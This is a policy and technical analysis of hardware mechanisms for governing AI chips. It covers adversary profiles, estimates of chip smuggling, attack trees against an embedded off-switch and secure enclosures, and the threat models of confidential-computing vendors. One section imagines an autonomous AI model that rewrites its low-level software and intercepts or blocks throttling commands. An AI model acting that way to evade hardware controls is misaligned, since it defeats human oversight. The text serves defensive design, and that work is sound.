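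| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that these levels describe operations, but it then applies them to actors by rating each actor according to the most capable operation it could run. The difference matters for states, because the most capable ones can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A mechanism that only an OC5 operation could defeat may therefore be fairly safe from a state that has better uses for its best people.

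RAND deliberately combined funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale, in which attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. This makes it easy to match attackers to defences, but real adversaries are often strong in one respect and weak in another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares RAND's levels with schemes that keep the dimensions separate. One scheme lists twelve types of actor, such as criminals and terrorists, and rates sophistication separately on a seven-step scale.

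Designers of hardware-enabled mechanisms have another reason not to copy RAND's budgets. The scale is for thieves who mostly start outside the victim's organisation and spend much of their effort getting in, whereas a chip's owner already has access. Even a hobbyist with a single chip has better physical access to it than a criminal gang that has to break into a data centre. RAND's experts also agreed more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5, the levels that matter most for a treaty.

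Ansari developed three tiers of adversary specifically for hardware governance, based on the attacks each could realistically carry out. Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, or rearrange their workloads so that a classifier mislabels them. Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state groups in countries that tolerate them. These groups could physically attack some chips with equipment anyone can buy. Tier 3 consists of nation states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. They could edit a chip's circuits, but doing so thousands of times would be implausibly expensive even for them. Ansari therefore worries more about a state planting a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

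Petrie describes only two adversaries. The main one is a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise, which wants to unlock many chips without anyone noticing. The other, which Petrie calls the ambitious threat model, is a nation state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. The secret project has the same budget as an attacker at RAND's top level, but it lacks the legal cover and the ability to intercept communications that RAND assumes such an attacker has, so it does not fit neatly on RAND's scale.

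The schemes disagree most about what a state would do. Ansari suggests that against Tier 3, a mechanism only needs to ensure that an attack leaves evidence, in the way that nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. This is enough for a treaty member that wants to remain in good standing, but not for Petrie's nation state, which attacks openly. Other countries would learn of the attack and might respond, but the chips would still be running. A treaty's threat model should therefore list "nation state" twice, once as a member that cheats in secret and once as a former member that attacks openly.

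### How chips have reached China

There is much more evidence about smugglers than about any other adversary in these schemes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought chips with the combined computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice US rules generally allow.

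Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer, so Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the total from both ends. For diversion, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, and increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. In outline:

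smuggled chips ≈ (alleged chips × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If half of the alleged chips reached China (a share invented for illustration) and a quarter of smuggling is detected, the total is 564,000 chips. A detection rate of 10 per cent raises the total to 1.4 million, and a rate of 80 per cent lowers it to 176,000. Epoch AI considers this range of detection rates plausible, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its simulations, which randomly varied all the uncertain numbers, gave a median of about 530,000 diverted chips.

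Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell, then adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers, some with a few dozen chips and others with orders in the thousands. This method gave a median of about 700,000. The final estimate combines the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion because it is based on specific cases.

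The two methods roughly agree, but both depend on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors miss. Two earlier estimates, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, also overlap with Epoch AI's, but the three are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its resale model from CNAS. Two cases account for about 90 per cent of the alleged computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the rest went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

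C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, documented three routes using Chinese government records, trade data and company filings:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came bundled into much larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials.
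- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion in imports, has an opaque ownership structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The first two routes add up to about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. They are good evidence of how the trade works but give almost no indication of its size. C4ADS believes the true volume is higher because it counted only chips named in the documents.

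### Logistics and hardware skill

The smugglers are good at logistics. They set up companies in several countries, find suppliers who ask few questions and change their routes when governments intervene. A letter that Senator Cotton's office published in October 2025 describes near-empty Megaspeed offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. According to *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, an article on the trade website 3DTested, the conspirators in the Supermicro case allegedly moved the servers' serial numbers to other machines after the shipments reached a warehouse in Southeast Asia. If so, they probably expected an inspector to check the numbers. The trick would not work if the inspector checked a private key inside the chip, which cannot be moved to another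 machine the way a label can.

None of these accounts describes an attack on a chip's hardware, but the smugglers had no reason to try one. The chips had no licence or location checks to bypass, so moving them was enough. The accounts therefore don't show that smugglers are incapable of such an attack.

They could probably pay for some expertise. One broker in Epoch AI's list, known only as Mike, handled chips worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price and $230 million on resale. The $50 million difference, from which Mike's group would have had to pay its costs, is five times the budget of an OC4 operation. Money alone would not buy a state's capabilities, and hiring chip engineers for a crime is risky. But a design should not rest on guesses, mine included, so the sensible entry in the threat model is "hardware skill unknown, with funds to acquire some".

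### One smuggling ring in all four schemes

The group in the Supermicro indictment is a good test case for the schemes. If the allegations are true, it had a front company, a network of brokers, about 80,000 chips and employees inside a server maker.

In the CNAS scheme, the smuggling ring is covertly adversarial, since its members risk prison if anyone notices. But Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Once the chips arrive there, US inspectors are unlikely to visit, so the new owner has little to fear from them and the setting becomes openly adversarial. The scheme therefore shows that a tamper-evident seal may deter the ring in Malaysia but be useless a few weeks later in China. It does not capture the ring's size or contacts.

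The ring has the commercial motive of Ansari's Tier 1 and the wealth of Tier 2, which correctly suggests that physical attacks are possible but would probably be selective. However, Ansari discusses supply-chain compromise only under Tier 3, and the ring's main strength was its influence over a supplier. The ring needed only influence over sales and shipping, which is very different from being able to change a chip's design.

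RAND's OC3 level fits the group's members well, because it covers both organised criminals and insiders. The OC3 budget of $1 million looks far too small for a group that allegedly handled $2.5 billion in goods, though turnover is not the same as money available for an attack. RAND's scale also does not include the number of chips, which determines whether attacking them one at a time is worthwhile.

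The ring resembles Petrie's secret $1 billion project in money, secrecy and scale, but nobody has shown that it has the hardware expertise. A chip that could withstand Petrie's adversary would very likely withstand the ring too, though an export rule may not need such a strong chip.

It is better to describe the ring by its separate properties. It had a lot of money, full physical access and tens of thousands of chips, but its hardware skill is unknown. It had strong influence over sales staff and no reported influence over chip design. It wanted to avoid being caught, at least until the chips reached China.

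### Insiders, suppliers and host states

RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against them takes a similar investment, though some of the defences differ. An insider has much less money and expertise than a gang but can already reach sensitive systems. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk. In the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts thought even OC1 attackers could feasibly use several routes that depend on human error, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

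For a hardware-enabled mechanism, the most dangerous insider may be an employee of the licensing authority who can misuse its signing keys. Insiders at the chip designer could leak firmware keys, and insiders at the verifier could delete a chip from the registry.

The chip designer may also have mixed motives. CNAS notes that export restrictions cost chip firms a lot of revenue, and proposes rewarding firms that add security features with better access to foreign markets. This gives the designer a reason to build the features but also to overstate their strength. Factories are a separate concern. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) traced threats from design through manufacturing and found that no single countermeasure is enough, so they recommend several layers of defence.

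A threat model that lists only criminals would leave out suppliers that can be a problem without breaking the law. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, concerns one such supplier, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023. The subsidiary took the name Aivres and kept buying and exporting advanced Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia. Asia Times attributes this to a loophole in the blacklist's rules. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Aivres was also one of Megaspeed's suppliers.

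The threat also depends on the country where the chips are. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes foreign spies working in secret, and that security is much harder for a company whose own government is prepared to use state power against it. A host state could likewise order an honest chip owner to hand over the hardware, or keep inspectors out, regardless of the owner's good record. Host states can also help the verifier. According to the letter from Senator Cotton's office, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling.

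### Verifiers and coalitions

A verifier that abuses its power is an unusual adversary because the mechanism already lets it reach every registered chip, so it does not have to be skilled. Spying on owners is only one possible abuse. Ansari warns that large AI companies might capture the regulator and use the rules against smaller competitors, academic researchers or open-source developers, and that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry. The registry risk is easy to overlook because the mechanism can work as intended and still give such a government an accurate list of who owns which chips.

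Adversaries can also work together and combine their resources. A smuggler who has only chips and a licensing official who has only keys are each a limited threat, but together they can run the chips indefinitely. Likewise, a state that controls a chip factory could help a company that claims to be acting alone. Assessing each party separately would miss these combinations, so the threat model should state which parties it assumes will not cooperate.

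One weakness of coalitions is that more people can talk or make mistakes. Relatedly, catching a repeat offender once can expose many earlier deals, which Epoch AI gives as a reason to think that investigators detect more chip smuggling than some other illegal trades. Petrie's proposal that several parties sign together exploits the weakness of coalitions, because a corrupt official then has to recruit others.

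### An AI model as the adversary

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by a group at Princeton University, assumes that the adversary may be a frontier AI model running as an autonomous agent, a malicious person, or both. The model may be able to execute code, rewrite the low-level programs it runs on, and interact with the operating system. Ordinary access controls are designed on the assumption that an accountable person started each program and that the program does what this person wants. A model with its own aims violates that assumption even if it uses only the permissions it was given.

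The Princeton group responds by slowing the model down, restricting the chip's fast memory through controls that no software can reach. In simulations, cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The design assumes that no adversary, even one with physical access, can alter the hardware on the chip. This is reasonable for a model confined to software, but it leaves out the laboratory attacks that Ansari expects from states. The mechanism is therefore much better suited to restraining an honest owner's untrustworthy model than to restraining a dishonest owner.

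Of the seven properties, the model may have considerable skill and speed, but it cannot physically handle hardware and has no official influence over suppliers. It could gain both by cooperating with a person, which is why the "or both" in the threat model matters. AI tools may also make human adversaries more skilled, even if the model has no aims of its own.

The command to slow down is a possible weak point. If it comes from an outside authority, the Princeton group expects that the model or a person may try to intercept or block it, and requires the chip to check that the command is genuine. This check doesn't help if the command is blocked. Petrie's off-switch avoids this problem because a chip that receives no new licence eventually stops. However, a model able to block messages could also stop an honest owner's chips by blocking their new licences.

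## Tracing attacks on a chip and matching defences to them

After listing assets and adversaries, an analyst works out how someone could defeat a mechanism by following it through its normal operation and looking for possible attacks at each step. Petrie's embedded off-switch is a good design to practise on because the paper gives circuit sizes and its own list of attacks. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype, so these attacks are threats to a proposal rather than known breaks of a product.

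### One licence cycle

Each of the thousands of security blocks on the chip goes through the same cycle independently:

1. The block generates a nonce, here a random number 128 bits long.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and passes them to the owner's server, which sends them to the authoriser, the body that issues licences.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and returns it by the same route.
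4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its circuits, and checks that the licence matches its current nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. Each operation that the block permits lowers the allowance by one.
7. At zero, the block stops the piece of logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

That piece of logic has to be simple but indispensable. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. If enough of these switches stop working, data no longer reaches the correct part of the chip and the results are useless.

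The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. Petrie cites a compact version with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random-number generator may need only 70. The whole block should therefore fit into 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

A block would accept an old licence only if it happened to generate the same nonce again. Petrie puts the chance at about 10<sup>−25</sup>, assuming 36 × 10<sup>12</sup> past licences. But the inputs in the paper's footnote give a smaller total:

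10<sup>3</sup> blocks per chip × 10<sup>6</sup> chips × 2 licences a day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>

The published total is ten times larger and fits 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses in most of the paper. The conclusion holds with either total. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches a past licence is about 10<sup>−26</sup> with the smaller total and 10<sup>−25</sup> with the larger. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each generated a thousand nonces per second in every block for a year, the expected number of matches would be about 0.00003 even with the larger total, and a match would top up one block once.

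### An attack tree for the off-switch

The off-switch can fail by letting a chip run or by stopping one, so its attack tree needs two goals:

- Goal 1: run at least 10,000 chips without permission
  - Get the blocks to accept a false licence
    - Replay an old licence
    - Break the cryptography
    - Extract a secret from the chip
    - Steal the authoriser's keys
  - Get past the blocks
    - Find a design flaw
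    - Bypass them with a modified program
    - Induce faults in their checks
    - Edit their circuits
  - Compromise the supply chain, so that the chips leave the factory with a back door
- Goal 2: stop chips that have permission to run
  - Destroy the authoriser's keys
  - Cut communications
  - Misuse a flaw, back door or fault detector in the blocks

Branches like these are alternatives, so an attacker can choose the easiest one. This is why people in computer security often say that a defender has to win every time and an attacker only once. Petrie argues that scattered blocks reverse this, because an attacker who targets the blocks individually has to succeed thousands of times on every chip without damaging it. If each attempt worked 99.9 per cent of the time (an invented rate), the chance of getting through all 10,000 blocks would be 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

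This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which is wrong if all the blocks share a flaw. It also assumes the attacker needs every block. Petrie's paper says this in its introduction, but later says disabling most of them would be enough. Manufacturers already sell processors with defective cores switched off, so a chip with some non-working blocks might still be useful to someone who could route work around them.

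### False licences

Replay becomes a realistic threat if the random numbers are not really random. An attacker who could limit a generator to a few values could soon reuse old licences. The defence is to combine several sources of randomness, so that the attacker has to bias them all. Because it is hard to verify that a generator works properly, Petrie also suggests including some blocks without one. These blocks build the nonce from their own ID and a count of the licences they have used, and they record each licence by setting an antifuse, a tiny permanent connection. Daily licences over five years would take about 2,000 antifuses. But setting one requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to disable that supply.

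Breaking the cryptography would let an attacker write valid licences for every chip that relied on it. The main design uses ECDSA, a common signature algorithm that quantum computers may eventually break. Because the algorithm is built into the circuits, no software update can change it. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, others would share a secret key with the authoriser, and a few would use no cryptography.

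A block without cryptography stores 10,000 random bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. The nonce picks 50 of the bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. About 100 licences over five years could reveal up to half of the stored bits. Petrie calculates that an attacker would then have to guess the 25 unknown bits in a typical licence, which takes about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or roughly a year at one per second.

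This estimate is too optimistic if the block issues a new nonce after each failed guess, because some nonces will select mostly bits the attacker has already seen. The attacker either knows each selected bit or guesses it correctly half the time, which gives a success rate of 3/4 per bit. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million, so the expected wait is only about three weeks. Storing more bits would solve the problem. With 40,000 bits, the same calculation gives an expected wait of about 100,000 years.

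Any block that stores a secret has a weakness that the main design avoids. An attacker might extract the secret by probing the circuits or through a side channel, an unintended leak such as a change in the chip's power use. Petrie's main defence is to give each block a different secret, so extracting one does not unlock the others. However, the authoriser needs a copy of every secret, and anyone who stole those copies could license all of these blocks.

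Mixing designs forces an attacker to defeat every kind of block, but it can also harm honest owners, because a fault in any one kind could stop the chip.

### Getting past the blocks

Exploiting a design flaw is the most dangerous attack on the blocks themselves, because every copy has the same flaw and having thousands of them gives no protection. Using different circuit designs makes a shared mistake less likely. O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component behaves as specified, for the most security-critical parts. A small block should be a good candidate. Nobody can patch hardwired circuits, so chips with a flaw remain vulnerable until their owners retire them. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at around three years, which limits the damage if the next generation fixes the flaw.

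In a bypass, the attacker rewrites a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie's defence is to audit the layout and make sure that every path has several blocks controlling it. If the audit misses one path, that could be enough for some programs to bypass the blocks.

An attacker can also induce faults by disturbing the chip's voltage or aiming a laser at the chip, to try to make a circuit accept an invalid licence. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, such attacks can defeat the firmware check on existing devices that lack protection against them. Fooling thousands of separate blocks that run their checks at random times should be much harder. Petrie also suggests fault detectors that reset the allowance when they detect a disturbance. But an unstable power supply could set off the detectors and stop an honest owner's chips,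 and a saboteur might trigger them deliberately.

Physical editing requires a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and add microscopic wiring. Most common models can't accurately edit features as small as those on advanced AI chips. Petrie would also place the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slip would ruin the chip. If each edit hypothetically took an hour, removing 10,000 blocks would take almost 14 months of continuous work per chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the machines are getting cheaper, and state laboratories may have better ones, but the number of edits should still make this attack rare.

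None of these defences helps if somebody has altered the chip's design before production. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits. If a state altered 10,000 chips out of a million, the smallest number that would defeat Petrie's main goal, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. Recognising the alteration among 80 billion transistors is much harder. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the complexity of modern chips makes it harder for attackers to find the security features, but also harder for inspectors to find a back door.

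### Attacks on the authoriser

The authoriser can protect its keys with shared signing, backups and separate keys for each batch of chips, as described earlier. Petrie would also keep the keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing and using keys. If a thief still obtained enough of a batch's keys to sign licences, every chip in the batch would accept forged licences for the rest of its life, because the matching public keys are part of the chips' circuits and the authoriser could not replace them.

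Licences that last for days protect owners against short communication failures, but the number of messages could also be a problem. A chip with 10,000 blocks must send 160 kilobytes of nonces for each renewal. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes again fits 1,000 blocks.) A data centre with 100,000 such chips has a billion blocks. If each block needs two licences a day, the authoriser would have to produce about 23,000 signatures per second.

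The load is heavier after a power cut, because every allowance restarts at zero and all the blocks need licences at once. An authoriser that could only handle the normal flow would take 12 hours to restart the data centre. A saboteur could therefore turn a brief power cut into a half-day outage. One signature covering many nonces might reduce the load, but each block would need extra circuitry to check it.

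The nonces also have to leave the data centre, and Petrie expects this to worry owners who keep theirs disconnected from outside networks. Their concern is reasonable, because encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a compromised chip could send out secrets in place of nonces.

### Is 40,000 transistors enough?

Ansari doubts that such a small block can be secure. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have long had to defend against side channels and induced faults, and those defences take up space, power and design effort. The block would need fault detectors, cryptography that takes the same time whatever the data, and masking, which hides real values by mixing in random ones. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight with these additions.

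The transistor counts support this objection for a single block. If the signature check takes 36,000 transistors, only about 4,000 are left for the random-number generator, the allowance counter, the essential logic and all the protection against faults. But the objection is weaker for side channels, which reveal secrets, because the main type of block checks signatures with a public key and has none. Blocks that share a secret with the authoriser do need side-channel protection, and every type needs protection against faults.

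The chip has room for larger blocks. If the extra defences tripled each block to 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would still take up 1.5 per cent of an H100. Petrie could probably meet the objection by allowing more transistors per block, although the extra power and design effort are harder to estimate. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design even if they take up little space.

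### Resisting, revealing and responding to tampering

Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection against physical attack. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter, tamper-evident hardware shows traces when someone alters it, and tamper-responding hardware reacts to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the ability or budget to defeat. Petrie's blocks rely mainly on tamper resistance.

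Tamper evidence suits places that inspectors can visit and where misuse does not have to stop immediately. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and data centres could use the kinds of seals and cameras used in nuclear monitoring. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but that it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

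Seals don't help in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. For Baker and colleagues, the main attraction of tamper-proof chips that refuse to run forbidden work is that a state could not misuse them even in a hidden facility. They also warn of major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that monitor its walls. For example, a fine wire mesh can run through the walls, and breaking it changes its electrical resistance. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The right response to an alarm depends on the goal. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the standard response erases secrets, including the key for signing reports, and permanently disabling the chip is optional. Erasing the key prevents the owner from forging reports, but the chip may still be able to compute. A chip with an off-switch therefore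 needs a response that disables it permanently, such as blowing many of its microscopic fuses.

Permanent disablement makes false alarms much more expensive. At the invented rate used earlier of one false alarm per million chip-days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 36 a year to false alarms.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing irregularities. Here the irregularities are in the enclosure, so cutting it destroys the key. The chip's firmware can be encrypted so that the chip won't start without the key. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Also, if one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy of the firmware, attackers could use it on all their chips.

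The response could also be partial, slowing the chip instead of shutting it down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises full shutdown as a single point of failure that also disrupts harmless work. Its method of slowing a chip reuses standard memory-control techniques and adds fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits. Slowing makes a false alarm less disruptive, but somebody with enough chips could still do a lot of work. If unlicensed chips ran at 1 per cent of full speed, as in one licensing scheme that Ansari describes, 10,000 of them would match 100 normal chips.

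### FlexHEG's single guarded processor

FlexHEG, the separate processor introduced earlier that checks whether the AI chip follows the rules, concentrates its security in one place. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original design; Petrie has worked on both approaches. The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect, encrypt or block everything that goes in or out. It shares one tamper-responding enclosure with the AI chip and its memory.

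This design can enforce more complicated rules than an off-switch. For example, the processors can pass along a running count of the operations behind each piece of data, so that the limit applies to a whole training run and not just to one chip. A separate processor is also easier for outsiders to audit than thousands of blocks inside a proprietary chip. Its designers can publish the plans, and could install three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision.

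The separation creates a new supply-chain threat, because somebody could intercept AI chips before they go into their enclosures. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each chip cryptographically with one processor, so that the chip cannot run without that processor.

Inspecting all the traffic also takes computing power. Ansari says the published literature has not addressed this overhead, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* roughly estimates that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power. Checking the rules would add to this.

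Heat is probably a bigger obstacle. The enclosures that protect cryptographic devices don't have to remove hundreds of watts of heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip cooled through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick would run 42 °C hotter than the outside surface. Newer chips produce up to 1,200 watts. Air holes or coolant pipes would help, but they require openings that an attacker could use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the fast data connections between chips must also cross the enclosure wall.

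Secure enclosures also make repairs difficult, because technicians should not open an enclosure once it is sealed. Large clusters need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. An enclosure for a whole rack is easier to design than one for a single chip, but it would need spare chips inside, and an attacker who opened it would reach every chip at once.

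The strongest existing enclosures meet the top level of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. As of April 2025, four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had this rating, and nobody had publicly broken them. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the standard was not written explicitly with nation-state attackers in mind, and that protection against them is still a subject of research.

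Researchers in the FlexHEG project have become more pessimistic about enclosures. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could break the best ones. By April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* said they probably could, though it could not estimate the cost per device.

### Reusing the counters in existing chips

The cheapest design uses the performance counters that chips already have. The H100 counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers, and new firmware could compare these counts with the limits in a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against a determined adversary. Users can reset the counters, as noted earlier. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) adds that somebody with full control of the host computer can also forge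 or suppress them, and that the H100 has no sealed log to preserve the true figures.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to estimate a chip's activity without trusting its counters. The verifier sends the chip a new puzzle and times the answer, which should take longer if the chip is busy with other work. In their tests, competing work measurably changed the response times, but they present the results as rough indicators rather than proof. Some of the puzzles also use a lot of power.

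### Choosing between the three designs

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered security blocks | An attacker must defeat thousands of circuits on each chip | One shared flaw can defeat them all | A new chip |
| FlexHEG | Designers can concentrate their defences on one processor and enclosure | Breaking the enclosure exposes everything inside; cooling and repairs are difficult | An enclosure and processor, possibly added to existing chips |
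| Reused counters | Cheap and quick to introduce | An owner who controls the host can falsify the counts | None, but new firmware |

Ansari recommends reused counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and FlexHEG for international verification. Ansari leaves out the scattered blocks, partly because no protective barrier surrounds them. That seems too strict, since Petrie lists secure enclosures among the possible defences. If the blocks sat inside an enclosure, an attacker would have to open it without triggering a response and then still defeat the blocks, although the owner would have to accept the enclosure's cooling and repair problems.

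Time may matter more than security in choosing a mechanism. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that new AI chips with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. A tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips might take one to three years. A government that needs a mechanism sooner would have to start with firmware and rely on inspections to make up for the firmware's weaknesses.

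## Checking what commercial secure hardware assumes

The quickest way to build a hardware-enabled mechanism is to reuse security features that AI chips already have. Most proposals to do this rely on confidential computing, which means running a customer's work inside a TEE. Cloud companies sell it as a way to keep customers' data private, but a verifier would use it to learn what a machine's owner is running. Before relying on it, a designer needs to know which attacks the vendor never tried to stop.

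### How to read a vendor's threat model

SEV-SNP, the confidential computing feature in AMD's server processors, is a good example because AMD (2020) published a table of the attacks it does and does not cover. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to run many virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, on one server. SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor.

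The first thing to check is what the vendor trusts. AMD trusts its own chip, the small security processor inside it, and the virtual machine. It assumes that everything else, including the hypervisor, the motherboard's firmware and any plugged-in device, is malicious and possibly working together. The 2016 and 2017 versions of AMD's technology assumed that the hypervisor had bugs but was not malicious, so it matters which version a proposal relies on.

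AMD does not cover attacks on the memory connection while the machine is running, which it considers very complex and demanding in local access and resources. It expects programmers to prevent most side-channel attacks by writing code that doesn't leak. It also excludes fingerprinting, which is identifying the program a virtual machine is running by observing its activity, because customers' data is usually more sensitive than their choice of software. Nor does it guarantee that a virtual machine will run, since the hypervisor can always refuse to run it.

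These exclusions are sensible for a cloud, but some have different consequences when the owner is the suspect. A cloud company that refuses to run a customer's program loses the customer, but an owner under a treaty might be glad not to run the verifier's monitoring program, so the designer has to make sure the chips can do nothing useful without it. Fingerprinting could let the owner detect when a test is in progress and follow the rules only then.

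Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs work alongside a TEE on an AMD or Intel processor, which adds a second vendor. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as covered, such as using a device to intercept data on the memory connection, and sophisticated ones as excluded. But Nvidia relies on AMD or Intel to protect data in the main processor's memory, and AMD excludes attacks on that connection in a running machine. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), AMD and Intel also exclude side channels and sophisticated physical attacks such as probing a chip under a microscope. A system built from several vendors' products is therefore subject to all their exclusions, even if the GPU vendor claims broader protection.

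Protection also depends on the chip's generation and settings. When one virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs, the links between them are unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts them. Nvidia also switches off the performance counters in its fully protected mode because they could leak secrets, which is a problem for any plan to use those counters as meters. A separate developer mode keeps the counters on but gives up the protection, so the verifier has to check which mode a chip is in.

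### The same chip in a cloud and under a treaty

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry standards group, aims to make breaking into a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack", according to the definition in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Whether an attack is economical depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A chip that meets this aim in a cloud can therefore fall short when used to enforce a treaty, because the attacker may have more to gain.

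The table extends a comparison by Gloria Z and marks which cloud assumptions still hold.

| Question | Cloud privacy | Treaty verification | Does the cloud assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the machine? | A cloud company, in a guarded building | The state or company under inspection | No: the guards work for the suspect |
| How long does a physical attacker have? | Perhaps one unsupervised visit | Years, with spare machines to practise on | No |
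| Who made the chip? | A vendor that everyone involved trusts | A vendor that may answer to one side's government | No, for at least one side |
| Who wrote the protected program? | The customer, who wants it to be secure | Possibly the party under inspection | Only if the verifier audits the program |
| Who might collude? | A few employees or other customers | Owner, software developer and perhaps vendor | No |
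| What is a success worth? | A customer's data, minus the business lost if caught | A secret lead in AI | No |
| Is the host's software hostile? | The vendor assumes so | Probably | Yes |

The first two rows matter most. A cloud company can back up its TEEs with cameras and locked cages, so the TEEs only have to resist a technician with limited time. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft for public review, distinguishes confidential computing from embedded devices, where the attacker often has physical access. Hardware under a treaty is like an embedded device in this respect, so payment terminals are a better precedent than cloud servers.

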